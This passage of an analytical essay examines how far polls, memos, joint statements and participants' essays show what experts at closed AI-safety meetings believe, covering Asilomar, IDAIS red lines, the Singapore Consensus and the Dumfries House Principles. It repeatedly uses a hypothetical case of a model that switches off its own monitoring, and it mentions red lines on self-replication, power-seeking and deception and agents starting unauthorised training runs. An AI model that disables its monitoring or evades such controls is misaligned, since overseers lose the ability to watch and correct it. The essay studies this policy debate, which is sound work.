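The organisers also listed areas of "broad consensus" and "active debate". These came from memos that attendees wrote and shared at the summit, not from the poll or the discussions there. A memo gives an attendee's views in words the attendee chose and had time to think about, which is an advantage over a rapporteur's notes. But memos are much weaker evidence of what a whole group believes, because only some guests write them and those who do choose their own subjects.

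The organisers did not say how many memos they had, how many people wrote them or how many made each point. They nevertheless wrote in their summary that attendees "broadly agree" that AI safety is short of talented people more than of money. Several memos proposed crisis plans or rehearsals, and the organisers inferred from these a broad consensus that preparing for several futures matters more than predicting which will arrive. The people who wrote those memos may well agree, but guests who would rather improve the predictions had no particular reason to write a memo saying that crisis plans matter less.

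Checking an AI-written summary claim by claim should catch invented statements. It is less likely to show that the model omitted or overemphasized a theme, and outsiders cannot check for this because the memos are not included with the summary. The poll independently supports one of the listed points. Memo writers thought concentration of power through AI that obeys its owners deserves more attention, and the 43 poll respondents who wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover largely agreed.

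### Invitations, reading lists and echoes

One commenter on the published results described an "echo chamber" effect, in which the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, recommend memos by some of the most prominent people who hold those ideas, poll the guests, and then present the results as what leaders in the field agree on. The commenter added that widely read memos by high-status people had argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover before the poll showed support for it. The commenter estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

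One of the organisers conceded that the summit selects for certain views, that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading those memos. The organiser thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied, adding that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, that many guests would have thought about these questions before the survey, and that many had probably answered before reading much. The organiser admitted not having full data on how much people had read before answering.

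The stronger criticism is of the guest list. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* reports that, for an earlier edition, a committee of eight advisers selected some guests and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. That method can find overlooked people, but they are likely to be ones the existing network already respects.

Such selection can create a large majority without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of a field belongs to one circle, and 85% of that circle but only 35% of everyone else wants more work on some risk. Half the field then wants more work on it (0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 35% = 50%). If the circle supplies 80% of the guests, however, 75% of all guests will want more work on it, even if everyone answers honestly. Another commenter listed five schools of thought with a stake in the subject, including campaigners for a pause in AI development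 and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

It is harder to judge how much the reading list mattered, but a poll at a public event gives some indication. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Among the 15 who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove much, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, but the result fits the organiser's view that the memos had only a limited effect on guests who had already thought about the subject.

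The audience had also arrived with unusual views. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave 5% to a very similar question. Self-selection does not explain the whole gap, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they asked more than two years later. The gap is still much larger than the average rise of six percentage points after the talk. At the summit, too, the choice of guests probably affected estimates of risk more than the memos did. Answers about where to put more effort may have been easier to influence, because the memos argued directly about that. The organisers could check by comparing answers received before and after the memos became available.

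The critic's complaint that the results came across as "leaders agree" is fair for some parts of the text but not others. The organisers called respondents "leaders and key thinkers", although CEA had explained in 2023 that it was trying to gather a mix of people who would benefit from meeting, not the people doing the most valuable work. The claims of consensus drawn from memos also go further than the evidence. But the poll itself shows wide disagreement, as the organiser pointed out in reply, with estimates running from 5% to 95%.

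### The guests who are missing from the figures

The survey is incomplete even as a measure of opinion at the summit. Some attendees may not have answered, and others may have answered but refused publication. The organisers acknowledged that relying on people who gave consent adds further bias, but their write-up does not give the number of attendees. The 2023 summit was planned for about 160 people. If 150 came in 2026, the views of 91 of them are unknown.

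Support among all 150 attendees for more effort on AI-enabled human takeover was between 29% (43 people), if none of the 91 whose answers are missing wanted it, and 89% (134 people), if all of them did. In general, when *k* of *n* published answers support a view and *N* people attended, the true share lies between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*. The width of this range is the proportion of attendees whose answers are missing, here 61 percentage points.

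Under the same assumptions, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment could be anywhere from 13% to 74%. The median could be almost anything, because more guests are missing from the results than appear in them.

The data cannot rule out these limits, but they are unlikely. Support would be half of all attendees or less only if at most 32 of the 91 missing guests shared the view. That is 35%, less than half the rate among the 59. People who decline to answer a survey or to publish their answers sometimes differ from the rest, but seldom by that much, so most attendees probably wanted more effort on human takeover. The published 73% is a much less reliable guide to the size of that majority. The organisers could narrow the range without identifying anyone by stating how many people attended, how many answered and how many of those withheld consent.

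### Surveys with a known list of invitees

A survey of a whole profession starts from a sampling frame, a list of everyone who could be asked. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to contact every researcher who had recently published in any of six leading AI venues. They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad.

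Missing answers create even more uncertainty in this survey than in the summit's. Because 85% of the people contacted are missing, a result of 47% on one version of the question is compatible with anything from 7% to 92% of everyone contacted. The survey is better evidence for other reasons. Publication records determined who received an invitation, so no committee could choose people for their opinions. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people worried about extinction to select themselves. Payment also gave people with little interest in the subject a reason to take part.

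The researchers then checked whether the people who had not responded differed from those who had. Women had responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have produced that figure.

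Inviting the right people to a poll does not fix a badly worded question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the researchers framed the question about extinction. The researchers had tried several wordings and got medians of 5% or 10%, which partly answers the objection. But they also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question gave examples of other unlikely events. The forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems, but AI systems already prove such theorems.

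Newer studies combine invitations with stated eligibility criteria. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions to take part. The researchers could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those (20%) led to a completed survey. They have no response rate for people recruited in other ways.

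The interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) came closer to the conversations of a closed workshop. The 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former employees of leading AI companies, were kept anonymous and could review their quotations before publication. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Ten participants had joined through professional connections or other participants' recommendations, so this group too partly reflects who knows whom. But Field and colleagues report inviting 182 people, so readers can calculate that the 20 who named this risk were 11% of those invited.

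## Joint statements, principles and open letters

A joint statement names its signatories, so readers can ask them whether they stand by it. Hosts' summaries and anonymous polls rarely allow this. But all the signatories have to be able to accept the wording, which would rule out much of what people say in a closed meeting.

People can be named in a joint statement for different reasons. Signatories have accepted the text. Contributors have supplied comments or ideas and may dislike how the drafters used them. Organisers may also thank people who did little more than attend. News reports often treat all of these people as signatories.

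A small committee usually writes the first draft, often before the meeting, because a large group cannot write a paragraph together. The organisers circulate the draft, collect objections and revise it. To decide whether the group agrees, they may hold a vote and keep whatever passes a threshold, stop revising when the objections stop, or let each person choose whether to sign. A list of signatures hides opposition because it leaves out everyone who refused to sign.

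### Why agreement favours general wording

Suppose the 40 guests at Joan Petrie's hypothetical workshop decide to publish a recommendation prompted by her story about the model that switched off its own monitoring. They agree to keep only wording that at least 36 of them (90%) accept.

| Proposed wording | Guests who accept it |
|---|---|
| Companies must tell a regulator within 24 hours if a model disables its own monitoring | 19 |
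| Companies must tell their boards promptly if a model disables its own monitoring | 31 |
| Companies must tell their boards about serious safety failures | 35 |
| Companies should have strong internal oversight | 39 |

Only the last version passes. Support grows as the wording gets vaguer, because people who accept a precise demand can normally accept a vaguer one that follows from it, and so can many who would reject the precise one. Petrie's employer, Halden AI, could endorse the last version without changing anything it does.

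Drafters drop reasons in the same way. Of the 39 guests who accept the final version, perhaps 21 fear that models will learn to escape human control and 18 fear lawsuits. If the drafters included either reason, too few guests would accept the statement, so they publish the recommendation without one. Readers then see that 39 people agree, but can't tell that a law protecting companies from lawsuits would satisfy only 18 of them.

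Drafters could print a minority opinion beside the agreed text, as some courts do. But hosts and campaigners generally want to show that a group is united, and dissenters may not want their names on an objection.

### Drafts that come before the meeting

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule. It had drafted an open letter, which it circulated among the guests and published about a week later. The letter called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

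Almost nobody could object to the letter, which mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming any and did not mention human extinction. An attached paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark gave the detail, covering subjects from unemployment to the control of superintelligent machines. It even quoted the AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion. But the letter offered the paper only as a source of examples, so people could sign without taking a side on any of it.

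The institute then opened the letter to everyone, and more than 8,000 people signed. Stephen Hawking, the most famous signatory, had not been in San Juan. The signatures show that many people, including leading AI researchers, were willing to support safety research in public when that was less common than it is now. They are not evidence of what the guests concluded, because the institute had written the draft and most signatories had not heard the discussion.

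*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety, describes its drafting more fully than most such documents. A planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft for the first conference, taking research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and from other lists of priorities. The paper names 13 of these lists, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the American standards agency NIST. All participants received the draft, and the drafters revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments.

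More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference on 26 April 2025. In an eight-hour open discussion with the time shared equally, each would have spoken for less than five minutes. A group that size can correct a draft and raise strong objections, but it can't write a detailed survey of a research field in a day, so most of the content must have come from the earlier documents and the written comments.

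Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the 2025 text. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met for the 2026 edition on 18 and 19 May. The new 14-member steering committee included all eight members of the 2025 committee, and more than 30 people appear in both years' lists. Some passages are nearly identical, such as one comparing AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, rival aircraft makers that share safety information.

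The 2026 edition is therefore a revision of the first one and does not confirm it independently. The changes are more informative about 2026 than the unchanged passages. Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that can act on their own. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

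Neither edition reports a vote or a threshold. The drafters aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and they avoided several likely disputes by limiting the subject. They excluded research on AI policy and gave special attention to "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. Song and colleagues also explained that they defined terms such as "intelligence" only to specify how the document uses them, not to claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's.

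These are sensible ways to get competitors and rival states to cooperate, but they also limit what readers can infer from the consensus. The summary of the 2026 edition lists several urgent research directions under each of seven policy headings, from cyberattacks to mental health. Experts who agree that all of these deserve research might still disagree completely about which to fund next. Drafters who want to include everyone's suggestions will also find it easier to add a topic than to remove one.

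### The vote at Asilomar

The best-known vote on a joint text about AI took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The Future of Life Institute invited more than 100 researchers, executives and others to a conference there. Beforehand, its staff collected recommendations from reports on AI by governments, companies and academics. They looked for overlaps, condensed the material into a list of principles and asked the invitees to comment and suggest additions.

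The institute revised the list before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed a few principles each and proposed changes, sometimes producing several versions of the same principle. The institute then surveyed all the attendees on each version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

A 90% threshold is demanding, and far more informative than a phrase such as "broad consensus". But it applied to each principle separately, so 90% of the attendees did not necessarily accept the whole list. Suppose there were 100 attendees and each of the 23 principles had exactly 90 supporters. If the same ten people objected every time, 90 attendees would have accepted the whole list. If objections to different principles were independent, the number would have been only about nine, since 0.9²³ is roughly 0.09. It could also have been zero, because the 230 objections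 could include at least one from every attendee.

The real figure was probably much closer to 90 than to 9, because people who dislike one principle about superintelligence tend to dislike the others, and many principles must have had more support than the minimum. Still, the published list has no scores, so a principle that everyone supported looks the same as one that barely passed. It also omits the proposals that failed, which would show where the attendees disagreed most.

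One principle begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. This wording allowed both people who expected superintelligence and people who doubted it to vote for the principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who attended, told the institute afterwards that he agreed with it as a scientist. But he was bothered that it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he thought would distract people from more pressing problems.

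Weld accepted the sentence but disliked the impression it gave. A vote, or a survey that measures only agreement, would count him as a supporter without recording his objection. Participants' own notes are a better source for objections like this.

The institute later invited the public to sign the principles, and thousands did. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting them. The signatories and legislators could only accept or reject a text that the attendees had settled in 2017, so their support shows that the principles were popular but is not further evidence of what the people at Asilomar thought.

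### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Smaller groups with similar concerns can agree on more precise demands. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Participants meet in private and then publish a statement with a list of signatories.

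| Meeting | Main proposals in the statement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should devote at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety; governments should require them to register models above certain thresholds |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, on self-replication and self-improvement, seeking power, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception |
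| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements to prepare for emergencies, a system for showing that models are safe, and independent research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that countries can verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design |

The demand for a third of spending is unusually specific for a joint statement, and it did not originate with the group as a whole. The four conveners co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper that appeared in the same month and asked companies and public funders for the same share. The statement does not show whether the other signatories argued about the figure at length before accepting it or found it in a draft and saw no reason to object.

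A statement signed by name is easy to attribute. Anyone can ask Russell whether he supports the Beijing red lines, and he can answer without breaching the meeting's confidentiality. It is harder to judge how well the statements represent the meetings, because they do not record rejected proposals or which guests chose not to sign. They do show that prominent scientists from rival countries publicly accepted the same text. But the scientists were not negotiating for their governments, so their signatures do not show that China and the United States agree.

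Even the specific statements leave important terms undefined. The Beijing line on self-improvement forbids an AI system to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Anthropic said at the Ashby Workshops that Claude does all of the company's coding, which presumably includes code for developing new models. If an engineer approves a large batch of such code without reading it closely, signatories might disagree about whether the company has crossed the line.

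All four conveners were also on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and all except Yao had been on the 2025 committee. When the Singapore and IDAIS texts agree, it is partly because some of the same people were responsible for both.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026, the day of King Charles's private summit, the public could read his speech and learn the names of some of his guests. Chan (2026) reported in *The king and AI* that the palace wanted the talks to "advance thinking" on principles that industry leaders, experts and wider society could champion. In his speech, Gioino reported, the King asked the guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI development, but nobody published any principles that day.

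The ten Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December, the day the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for people who had worked on them. They are named after the summit that started this work. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they "evolved through further confidential discussions" that the foundation had facilitated since September. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, a statement for the King's charity, wrote that they "build on the discussions" at the summit.

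Neither announcement explains who wrote the first draft, how many discussions followed or whether all the September guests took part, so readers cannot tell which ideas came up at Dumfries House and which came later. Headlines tended to obscure the time between the summit and publication. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) gives the right sequence in the article, but anyone who saw only the title would think the guests had agreed on the text in September. The principles are evidence of what Ditchley was willing to publish in December after consulting the participants, but poor evidence of what anyone said at the summit.

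Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings. The first describes AI as an engine of human progress. Others call for AI to serve people and the environment, for those with power over it to be accountable, and for its benefits and burdens to be divided fairly. Two concern opportunities in work and education. Most people could accept these headings, whatever they think about the danger of advanced AI.

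At the reception the King acknowledged that the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement, as Thesis9 also reports. The public accounts do not identify the subject of the disagreement, but the speed of AI development is a likely one, because the companies had publicly taken opposite positions on it. Just before the summit, Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the industry might need to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called slowing down "well worth the cost", Chan reported. Jensen Huang opposed a coordinated pause and wanted to leave safety to each company.

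The principle closest to this dispute is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Amodei could take it as support for a slowdown, and Huang as advice that each company should follow in its own way. The participants may never have discussed a pause in the autumn talks, but if they did and failed to agree, they might well have ended up with a sentence like this one.

Ditchley said its principles could not resolve every philosophical question, including what AI might ultimately become, and were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. These limits make the text easier to accept for companies that disagree about superintelligence or dislike regulation.

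The text below the headings is more concrete. Citing Politico, Thesis9 reports that each principle has a set of practical implications. One is that people affected by the most serious decisions about health, justice, education and security should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part. A journalist could check whether such an appeal exists. However, hospitals, courts and schools would usually have to provide it, so a company that only supplies the AI model could support this idea without taking on much of the work.

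General wording is also easy to misreport. One heading reads "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported this as a statement that humans must always be in control of AI because the stakes are ultimate. That is a much stronger demand, because a company can be accountable for a system it failed to control, and the heading covers only the most serious cases. Constantin kept closer to the original, writing that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.

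### What a named contributor has agreed to

The Ditchley Foundation described the guests at the reception as people who had contributed to the principles, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but it did not call any company a signatory. Reporters described the companies' role in stronger terms. Reuters, in a story published by The Straits Times as *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), said the guidelines were "developed with" the companies. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, used the word "agreed" but noted that the principles carry no list of signatories.

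| Source | The companies' role |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Foundation | People from the companies contributed to the principles |
| The Straits Times | The guidelines were "developed with" the companies |
| Faisal | The rules were "agreed with" people from the companies |
| Thesis9 | The companies "have put their names to" the values and are "signatories" |

Somebody who contributes to a text may have opposed half of it, and an employee may take part without authority to commit the employer. So the participation of people from Amazon does not show that Amazon accepts the ten principles, although a company that strongly disliked them would probably have kept its name out of the announcement.

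OpenAI went further than the other companies in Ditchley's announcement, which quotes George Osborne, who leads its work with governments, as saying "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI". He was speaking as an OpenAI executive, so it is fair to say the company welcomed the text. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the principles an "important initiative", according to ABC News, which praises the project but leaves open whether his company accepts each principle. The announcement has no comparable statement from Nvidia, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon.

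Even Osborne's welcome does not commit OpenAI to any particular action. The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, and no body checks whether companies follow them. Thesis9 argues that they could still be useful because campaigners and regulators can quote them when a company's conduct falls short. That is plausible for OpenAI, but Anthropic or Amazon could reply that some of its staff had joined a confidential discussion and that the company had never adopted the resulting principles.

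The Singapore Consensus raises the same problem on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues list contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, among others. These participants gave feedback on the document, but the list does not show who approved the final version. Reporting that American and Chinese AI companies had agreed on research priorities would therefore overstate what the document supports.

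Hosts could easily fix this by publishing separate lists of the organisations that endorse a text, the individuals who endorse it and the people who only commented. If participants accepted Ditchley's usual terms, hosts could also describe the disagreements over the Dumfries House Principles without revealing who took which side.

### Letters open to people who never met

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, resembles the Beijing statement but came about differently. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and more than 70 organisations had signed it by the launch. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

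The organisers did not present the call as the outcome of a private meeting. The private meeting most clearly connected to it, The Future Society's closed session on red lines, took place three months after the launch. The call had left the choice of red lines to governments, so a Nobel laureate who signed it in September has not endorsed the list that The Future Society published after the session, even though The Future Society was behind both.

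A joint statement from a meeting may reflect some deliberation, because the participants had a chance to hear objections and change the wording. But there are usually few participants, and the hosts chose them. An open letter can show much wider support, but its signatories may have read it quickly, and most had no influence on what it says.

The Puerto Rico letter and the Asilomar Principles began with people who had met, and others who had not been at the meetings signed later. When reading a list of signatories, it helps to know who could have changed the text. Weld could have done so at Asilomar, but someone who signed on the institute's website a year later could not. Published lists don't always separate the two groups, so readers may have to compare the signatories with a list of attendees, if the organisers have released one.

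### One red line in three documents

Repeated citation can make a single agreed sentence look like several findings, as the Beijing statement's line on self-improvement shows. IDAIS participants published the line in March 2024. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a paper by Joshua Clymer and 12 co-authors that grew out of a workshop of about 20 people, cited it in April 2025. CSET's January 2026 report on its own workshop cited both the line and the paper.

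The CSET report mentions an international dialogue and an expert workshop that both treat self-improving AI as a serious concern, and a reader may count CSET's own participants as a third group. But the workshop started from the dialogue's conclusion. Clymer and his co-authors took up the line proposed in the Beijing statement, rather than asking 20 people who had never seen the statement where they would draw one. They pointed out that nobody had made clear what meaningful human approval would require, and worked on that.

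The groups also overlapped. Two of Clymer's co-authors, Fynn Heide and Saad Siddiqui, worked for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation that runs IDAIS. Another, Sören Mindermann, helped to write both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Such overlap is normal in a small field. The people who drafted a red line are well placed to explain it, but their later paper is not independent support for it.

CSET's citations add even less to the count. Drafters cite proposals to describe a debate, whether or not they or their guests support them, so the citations don't show how many CSET participants would have accepted the Beijing line. To show that, CSET would have had to ask the participants whether they accepted it and publish the result.

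The idea is also older than all three documents. One of the Asilomar Principles states that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". It passed a 90% vote of a larger and more varied group seven years before the Beijing meeting. Russell and Bengio took part in both, so the two texts are not fully independent, but the vote is better evidence of wide concern about self-improvement than the later citations are. It is weaker evidence for the specific limit set in Beijing, because people who want strict controls may not want to require human approval and assistance for every improvement.

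The 2025 paper strengthens the case for the red line with arguments and practical proposals. Clymer and his co-authors describe how automated AI research could become dangerous and recommend four safeguards. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does much of the work. They should be able to detect AI agents that misuse the company's computers, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. They should tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic new capabilities, and they should protect their most important software from theft. Readers can judge whether these measures would work even if they don't know who attended the workshop or how many guests agreed.

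## Participants' own essays, talks and notes

A participant who writes alone doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so an essay or blog post can include the reasons and doubts that drafters leave out of joint statements. How much it reveals about a meeting depends on the kind of account. Suppose three guests write about the invented workshop where Joan Petrie said her company's model had switched off its own monitoring.

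The first guest publishes an essay arguing that companies should have to tell their boards about such incidents. The author stands behind every claim in it, but readers may learn almost nothing about the workshop. The second describes the event, including the venue, the mood and how worried people seemed, giving first-hand evidence of one guest's impressions. The third publishes notes of what other people said, including the story of the model. Only these notes make Petrie's information public. They are also the hardest to check, because readers know who wrote the notes but not who made the claims.

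Many accounts mix these forms. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, an organiser's post about a 2025 workshop on life after AI overtakes people, keeps them apart. It names the speaker of each of 13 talks and summarises most of the talks in a sentence or two. The organiser's own opinions follow under the heading "My Takeaways", so readers won't mistake them for the speakers' joint conclusions. One of these opinions is that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible future in which such AI exists and human interests still count. Most closed meetings don't allow guests to name speakers in this way.

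### Two essays and one workshop

Two essays from November 2025 are linked to CSET's closed workshop on automating AI research, held that July. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points on which the two camps agree. It gives the views of Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and of Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*.

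According to a note in the essay, it originated at the workshop, where Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and were "quite surprised when the effort failed". Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with the others at the workshop, at The Curve and elsewhere, and they rewrote it until they were satisfied that it gave their views. The essay is therefore reliable about what they thought in November, even if Carlini misremembered some of those conversations, but much less informative about what anyone said in July.

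The five agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if such systems arrived within ten years, the results would not be normal at all. They think AI could match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. All five want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

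Words such as "could" and "might" made agreement easier, as they do in joint statements. But the five also explain what they still dispute. All of them think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, Kapoor and Narayanan because they don't expect it any time soon. The three who co-wrote *AI 2027* agree "only barely". Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of it by 2030, Larsen by 2033 and Lifland by 2035.

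Readers can also hold named people accountable for their forecasts. The five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so this forecast already looks too cautious.

CSET's own report, published two months after the essay, stressed how much the guests disagreed. Someone who read only the report would think the experts were deeply divided, while someone who read only the essay might think they had largely resolved their differences. Both accounts can be accurate, because the report is mainly about where automation will eventually lead and the essay is mainly about the next few years. The essay also covers five people but mentions only two of them being at the workshop.

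Still, it was a notable result that workshop participants looked for near-term disagreement and failed to find it, and Toner and colleagues give this very little weight. In an endnote, they refer readers to the essay for "points of agreement". The two accounts also differ on the workshop's length, which was a day and a half according to CSET and two days according to the essay.

The report also describes a dispute about whether AI that can do AI research would be good at other work too. Some guests found this obvious, while others thought it would require costly data collection in each new field. The report doesn't identify anyone on either side. In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue under their own names that developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory alone because they will need feedback from the real world. Readers can therefore question them about the second view, although the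 essay doesn't show that Kapoor argued for it at the workshop.

The essay does not show that the two camps had converged. Before it appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two positions is "surprisingly hard" to find. They see each position as a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology changes society, so combining them risks contradiction. The *AI 2027* side often asked them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would be much like 2025. That side then asked about 2035 or 2045 and saw the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview.

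In the same post they announced a forthcoming joint statement and thanked Carlini for organising it. This did not contradict their position, because the essay lists predictions and policies that two unchanged views of the future share, while a middle ground would be a third view. The AI Futures Project, on the other side, had also called its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

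The post also contains an argument for confidentiality. Over the previous year, Kapoor and Narayanan had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations that participants could edit before publication. They found these more useful than exchanging essays, partly because people felt freer to ask "stupid questions".

The second essay is by Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped organise the CSET workshop, draft its report, or both. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Newman argues that people underestimate how far AI is from automating software engineering. He says a large project requires skills that don't show up in any single task, such as spotting one change that will prevent a whole category of faults. He draws on two of his own projects. Google Docs began as about one person-year of work by three friends who dealt with problems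 as they arose. Scalyr, a system for analysing computer logs, took about 100 person-years, and Newman thinks he could not have managed it when he was younger.

Newman then makes a rough forecast. AI models could succeed half the time at tasks of about two hours, and one study found that this length doubled every seven months. A project of 100 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes 200,000 hours, which is 100,000 times as long, or between 16 and 17 doublings. Newman uses 16, which gives early 2035, and adds a few years for AI to become fully competent. If the doubling time has shrunk to four months, as the study tentatively suggested, the date moves to the early 2030s. Newman warns against taking any of these dates too seriously, since they depend on a single graph.

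The essay never mentions the workshop, but the CSET report connects the two. Toner and colleagues describe how someone who expects slow progress might argue that the tasks AI now automates are unusually easy to define and assess, and they cite Newman's essay in an endnote. Newman is also one of the report's authors. The citation shows that he supports the argument publicly, but not whether a guest made it in July, Newman brought it to the workshop himself, or the drafters added it in the autumn.

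A signed essay can also contain unattributed private material. Newman quotes and argues against a paragraph from an unpublished forecast that someone had asked him to review. He does not name the forecast's author, so readers see both sides of a private exchange but can identify only Newman.

### The Curve

The Curve, the partly closed conference in Berkeley, drew about 350 people in October 2025. Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, sent out a long letter about it, which Newman's newsletter later republished. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser warned readers of "vague sourcing" in places because some sessions had been on the record and others off it.

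As a result, the letter names some speakers but not others. Pariser credits Helen Toner with suggesting that AI may always be "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem equally hard. But the claim that AI now wrote 90% of the code at one leading company comes from "a senior lab official". Another unnamed person told Pariser that this was "a bit of a canard", because the companies know exactly how to adapt their models to their own well-defined jobs. Readers can't judge which of the two was better placed to know. Newman's essay, published soon afterwards, also mentions disputed reports of 90% at one company. Both writers may have had the same remark in mind, so the essay and the letter don't count as two independent sources for the figure.

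Pariser also watched Kapoor and *AI 2027*'s lead author discuss what they agreed on. According to the letter, both thought that the coding tasks AI can do alone might quadruple in size within a year, and that revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026. Neither figure appears in the essay that Kapoor and colleagues published the following month. They may have omitted the figures because they were less sure of them, or because the figures were passing remarks. Pariser doesn't specify whose revenue it was, so nobody can check the revenue forecast.

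The letter is weaker evidence about the conference as a whole. Pariser reports "broad consensus" that AI progress would keep accelerating and calls it a "majority opinion" that AI was already displacing entry-level workers, but one person at a 350-person conference with several sessions at once hears only a small fraction of the attendees. He is more careful with his main idea, that researchers should worry less about making individual models safe and more about how billions of them will interact. He labels it his own theory and admits that he is applying a way of thinking he already liked.

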